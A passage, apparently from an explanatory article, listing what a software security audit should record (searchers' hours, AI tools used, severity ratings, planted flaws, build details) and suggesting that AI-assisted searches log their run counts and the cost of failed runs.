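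| Everyone who searched, including those who found nothing, and their hours on each component | Without this, the team can't tell whether finds became rarer or people left |
| The AI models and tools each person used, and which reports they could already see | People who shared a model or read the same reports aren't independent |
| The first and final severity of each flaw, under rules that stay the same | A change in the rules can look like a change in the software |
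| Any planted flaws, and who found them | They show which components received a real search |
| The exact build and settings, and the code change that introduced each flaw | The team can later tell whether a newly reported flaw was there during the audit |

For AI-assisted searches, *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) also recommends recording the number of runs and the cost of those that failed. Finding one flaw in two runs is very different evidence from finding one in two thousand.

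Volunteers may dislike filling in timesheets, so the organisers could ask for rough hours once a day and log the rest automatically. They should also keep the records after release and add any flaws found later that were already in the audited build. The team can then compare its estimate with what others found.
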